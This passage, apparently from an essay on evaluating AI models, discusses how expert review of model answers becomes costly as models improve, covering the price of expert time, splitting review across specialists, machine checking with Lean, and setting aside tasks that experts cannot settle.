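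Review also becomes very expensive before it becomes impossible. Foody guessed in 2025 that within two or three years the legal scholar Cass Sunstein might have to spend a week probing a model to find a mistake in its answers. Cowen thought this would happen in less than a year. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour week would cost the developer $6,000 for one mistake, and someone would still have to write the task.

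When no single expert can judge a piece of work, several together may be able to. A plan to close a factory in Germany might be too broad for any one reviewer, but an employment lawyer can check the part about the works council and an accountant can check the costs. Each reviewer only has to know more than the model about one part. Checking the parts separately won't show whether they fit together, so someone still has to read the whole plan.

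If that fails too, more opinions won't help much. A developer can look for a way to check the answer by machine, as mathematicians do with Lean, or wait and measure what happens when somebody acts on it. Otherwise the developer should set the task aside without a score, as Zhai and colleagues did with the questions from Humanity's Last Exam that their experts couldn't settle.
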